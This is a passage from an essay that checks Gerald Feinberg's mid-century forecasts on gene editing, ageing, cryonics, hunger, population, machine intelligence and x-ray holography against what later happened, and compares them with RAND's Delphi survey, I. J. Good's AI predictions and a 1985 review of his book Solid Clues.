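A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. None explicitly allowed it. In May 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Much of the world debated He's experiment only after the twins had been born, so these bans did not result from the kind of prior agreement Feinberg wanted.

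Gene editing that patients cannot pass on to their children is now part of medicine, though it is very expensive. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them to restart production of fetal haemoglobin, and return them. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed to correct the single-letter DNA error behind his rare liver disease.

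### Longer life and freezing

The United Nations estimates that average life expectancy worldwide rose from about 56 years around 1970 to about 73 in 2024. The gain came largely from saving children and from treating infections and heart disease. The maximum human lifespan has barely increased. The longest verified life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

Ageing research has had better results in animals. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice by roughly a tenth, even though treatment began when the mice were already about 20 months old. Nobody has shown that any drug slows ageing in people. Feinberg forecast in 1966 that ageing would prove controllable, and the forecast remains open because the time limit he set runs until 2166.

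Nobody has revived a frozen person either. James Bedford, frozen in January 1967, is still in storage in Arizona. But the research Feinberg wanted has advanced. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota reported that it had stored rat kidneys at very low temperatures for up to 100 days, rewarmed them and transplanted them into rats, which survived on them. The team used vitrification, which loads tissue with protective chemicals so that it turns to glass instead of forming ice. In July 2025 an American couple had a baby from an embryo frozen since 1994. Feinberg's cooling formula was right about storage. The unsolved problem is cooling something as large as a human body to storage temperature and rewarming it without wrecking it.

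Human hibernation also appealed to other forecasters of the 1960s. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener included it in *The Year 2000* (1967), in a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by that year. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight experts later judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The forecasts of hibernation, one for hours and one for years, received two of the four worst scores.

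### Hunger and population

Feinberg expected technology and the spread of Western culture to solve "most of our immediate problems" in a relatively short time. Hunger has declined since then, but after 57 years it is still not solved. By the Food and Agriculture Organization's estimates, about 37% of people in developing countries were undernourished around 1970. In July 2025 it and four other UN agencies estimated that 673 million people, or 8.2% of the world's population, had gone hungry in 2024. New varieties of wheat and rice account for much of the decline, as Feinberg would have expected.

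*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), published five years before the book, gave a better account of why hunger would last. It collected forecasts from 82 specialists for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. One panel expected efficient production of synthetic food within 40 years. Another thought that a worldwide system for distributing food might not exist until later in the 21st century. Gordon and Helmer therefore warned of an "ominous gap" between the food that the world could produce and the food that people would actually get. They were right about the gap, although the synthetic food forecast was wrong. The famines that UN-backed monitors confirmed in Sudan and Gaza in 2025 came from war and blocked supplies, which better crops cannot fix.

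Feinberg did better on population. Women worldwide averaged nearly five children in the late 1960s and about 2.3 in 2024, and annual population growth has fallen from about 2% to under 1%. The UN projected in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. So birth control will probably remove the danger of endless growth, but the "relatively short term" crisis will have lasted more than a century, and the population has already more than doubled, from 3.6 billion to over 8 billion.

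The RAND panel made the same mistake. It forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few, and about 8 billion in 2100. The world passed 8 billion in 2022, and *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own review of the survey, put the error at about 80 years. The panel did recognize that people's acceptance of birth control, rather than its availability, was the hardest thing to predict. Feinberg did not address acceptance when he remarked that "some form of birth control" would probably settle the matter.

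### Was 2019 the right date?

In 1990, Feinberg recalled that the book had looked 50 years ahead, to 2019. That would give his forecasts more time to come true than the "few more decades" in Branscomb's 1969 review.

If Feinberg meant 2000, he was early with everything, but if he meant 2019, he was on time with genes and only a few years early with machines. In 2000 the best evidence for his forecasts was a French trial that had just restored the immune systems of two infants by adding a working gene to their bone-marrow cells. There was nothing comparable in machine intelligence or ageing. By 2019 He Jiankui had edited the twins' genes, and a computer had beaten one of the world's best players at Go, but no machine came close to doing general office work. ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, Casgevy a year later and KJ Muldoon's treatment in 2025.

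His fear that people would by then have lost their detachment was wrong on either date. The forecast is hard to check, since people who had lost their judgement might not notice. But he expected the loss to come from changes such as altered genes and longer lives, and almost no one alive in 2026 has had their genes altered. People also argue about AI constantly, which is a sign that they have kept their detachment.

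Gordon and Helmer are a useful comparison because they asked for dates. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires separately and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round, to keep the most persuasive person from deciding the result. The median date for correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes moved from 1993 to 2000, and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. The French trial makes that a very good forecast, though it added a gene and did not repair the faulty one. A minority had argued that the correction would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to intervene in an embryo they could not reach. They hadn't considered treating blood cells after birth.

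The RAND experts did worse on the more exotic items. They expected machines that would score above 150 on ordinary IQ tests to exist by 2000, about 25 years too early. The science panel's median date for extending human intelligence by linking the brain directly to a computer was 2020, and the automation panel's was 2010. Neither panel was close to agreement, and a quarter of the scientists answered "never" or something near it. Implants that link the brain to a computer now exist, but they restore lost abilities rather than extend intelligence. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported that 256 electrodes in the brain of a man with motor neurone disease let a computer turn his attempted speech into text with about 97% accuracy. The experts listed chemical control of ageing, which would add 50 years to life, only among the things they found conceivable by 2100. They were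 more cautious on that subject than Feinberg's book, and so far their caution looks justified.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, made bold and precise AI forecasts, and Muehlhauser (2016) traced how his dates changed. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. He thought such a machine could then design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine existed in December 2026, 22 years after the end of that range.

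Good's forecast was wrong, but anyone can measure the error, and Good himself could see it and revise his forecast. Nobody can check what survives of Feinberg's 1969 forecast of machine intelligence in this way. Specialists at the time were more cautious than Good. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% said machines would take more than 50 years, or until after 2022, to reach adult human intelligence.

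### *Solid Clues* and its critic

Feinberg returned to forecasting in *Solid Clues* (1985), a book about the next few decades of science. The New York Review of Books reviewed it that September under the title *Brave New World*. The reviewer was probably Max Perutz, a molecular biologist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on protein structures. He complained of "glib forecasts" that carried current trends "into the clouds of science fiction", and he gave reasons, so his objections can be compared with Feinberg's forecasts point by point.

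Feinberg correctly predicted that computers would become "partners in human thought". Mathematicians and programmers now work with AI systems every day. A reviewer of the book objected that computers would have to acquire consciousness first, and that nobody could say whether this was possible. In practice, people started working with AI systems without settling whether they are conscious. The reviewer also pointed out that a nerve cell may connect to more than a thousand others, while a switch in a computer connects to about three. Engineers got round this limit by simulating densely connected networks in software.

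Feinberg's reasoning was also better than it must have looked at the time. He wrote that once people can clearly describe what an intellectual activity accomplishes, they can eventually teach computers to do it, and he did not say they must understand how people do it. Modern AI training works much like this, because a system can learn from a clear measure of success. This is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, where a program can check a proof.

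Feinberg proposed that the partners could communicate through speech, which computers would learn to understand, or through a direct connection to the brain. Only speech worked on a large scale. The reviewer concentrated on the brain connection and argued from physics that nobody could read thoughts from outside the skull. Nerve signals have such low frequencies that their wavelengths run to hundreds of kilometres, and a wave cannot show details much smaller than its own length. But that limit applies to observers far from the source. A sensor a few centimetres from the brain measures the local field, and physicists had been mapping brain activity magnetically in this way since around 1970. The reviewer's conclusion was still sound, since these maps are far too coarse to pick out single nerve cells. He was too pessimistic about implants, which he thought would need thousands or even millions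 of electrodes, whereas the Davis team needed 256.

Feinberg and the reviewer also disagreed about hardware. Feinberg expected the parts of a computer to shrink until they were packed as closely as atoms, making computers millions of times more effective. The reviewer cited two Bell Laboratories scientists who knew of no chemistry for switches that small, but thought a chip might soon hold 10 billion switches instead of the million it held in 1985. By 2024 Nvidia was selling processors with about 100 billion switches on each chip, 100,000 times as many as in 1985. Each switch also works about 100 times faster, for a combined gain of around ten million times. Computers have therefore improved as much as Feinberg expected, and the reviewer was right that this would not need or use switches made of single atoms.

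Feinberg said that the cure or elimination of genetic diseases was among the developments most likely "in the very near future". The reviewer thought this ignored the main difficulty. Doctors would have to put a healthy gene in exactly the right place, and he saw "no techniques in sight" for doing so. But a week before the review's date, Oliver Smithies and colleagues had reported in *Nature* that they had inserted DNA at a chosen spot in human cells, in the gene that is faulty in sickle-cell disease. Only about one in a thousand of the cells that took up the DNA had it in the right place, and patients waited another 38 years for the treatment Casgevy.

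Feinberg was right that precise correction was possible, but the reviewer was right about when it would come and what would happen before then. He warned that a gene inserted at random might damage another gene, and several children in the French trial and a similar British one later developed leukaemia for that reason. He also predicted that prenatal testing would greatly reduce the number of babies born with severe genetic diseases long before anyone could cure them. In Cyprus, births of children with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia, had already fallen from 70 a year to two.

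The review contains no forecast by Feinberg about cloning. The reviewer only remarks, accurately, that biologists had cloned plants and amphibians but had failed with mice. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996 and the first mouse cloned from an adult cell in 1997. No one has credibly reported cloning a person.

So far, the reviewer has been more accurate than Feinberg about growing organs. Feinberg thought that once biologists understood how organs develop, they could grow new ones from a patient's own cells, which the immune system would accept. The reviewer objected that a liver cell in a dish does not grow into a liver, and that a heart or kidney is an intricate arrangement of many kinds of cell. Shinya Yamanaka solved part of the problem in 2006, when he found how to return adult mouse cells to a state from which they can become any tissue. Biologists now grow tiny, simplified versions of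 many organs. But in 2026 nobody could get a full-sized kidney grown from their own cells, and surgeons trying to relieve the shortage of donor kidneys were transplanting kidneys from gene-edited pigs, with drugs to prevent rejection.

The reviewer made forecasts too, and they came true faster than Feinberg's. He expected a clot-dissolving protein then in trials to help treat heart attacks, and American regulators approved it in 1987. He thought engineered cells might soon make the clotting proteins that people with haemophilia lack, which happened in 1992. He also wanted computers to drive cars, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. He mostly started from work already under way in clinics and laboratories. That is a good method for forecasting the next ten years, but it would have missed most of what made 2026 different from 1985.

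### Holograms of a virus

Feinberg made his most precise forecast in the 1990 interview with Shafer, when he said he expected x-ray holography "with large magnifications" within five years, by 1995. X-rays have much shorter wavelengths than visible light, so a hologram made with them can record much finer detail, which people could then view in visible light, greatly enlarged. Feinberg looked forward to examining a virus enlarged to the size of a dog.

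Feinberg was partly right. People did get the enlarged images of viruses he wanted, but mostly by using electron microscopes on frozen samples, a technique he hadn't mentioned. In 1992 Ian McNulty and colleagues at Brookhaven used x-ray holograms to resolve features of 60 nanometres in a gold test pattern, about three times finer than an ordinary light microscope can manage. Many viruses are hardly bigger than that, so the method would have shown them as blobs. Holograms of individual viruses came in 2018, when physicists at Stanford used an x-ray laser to image unusually large ones in flight. By then biologists could already see the insides of viruses almost atom by atom with electron microscopes.
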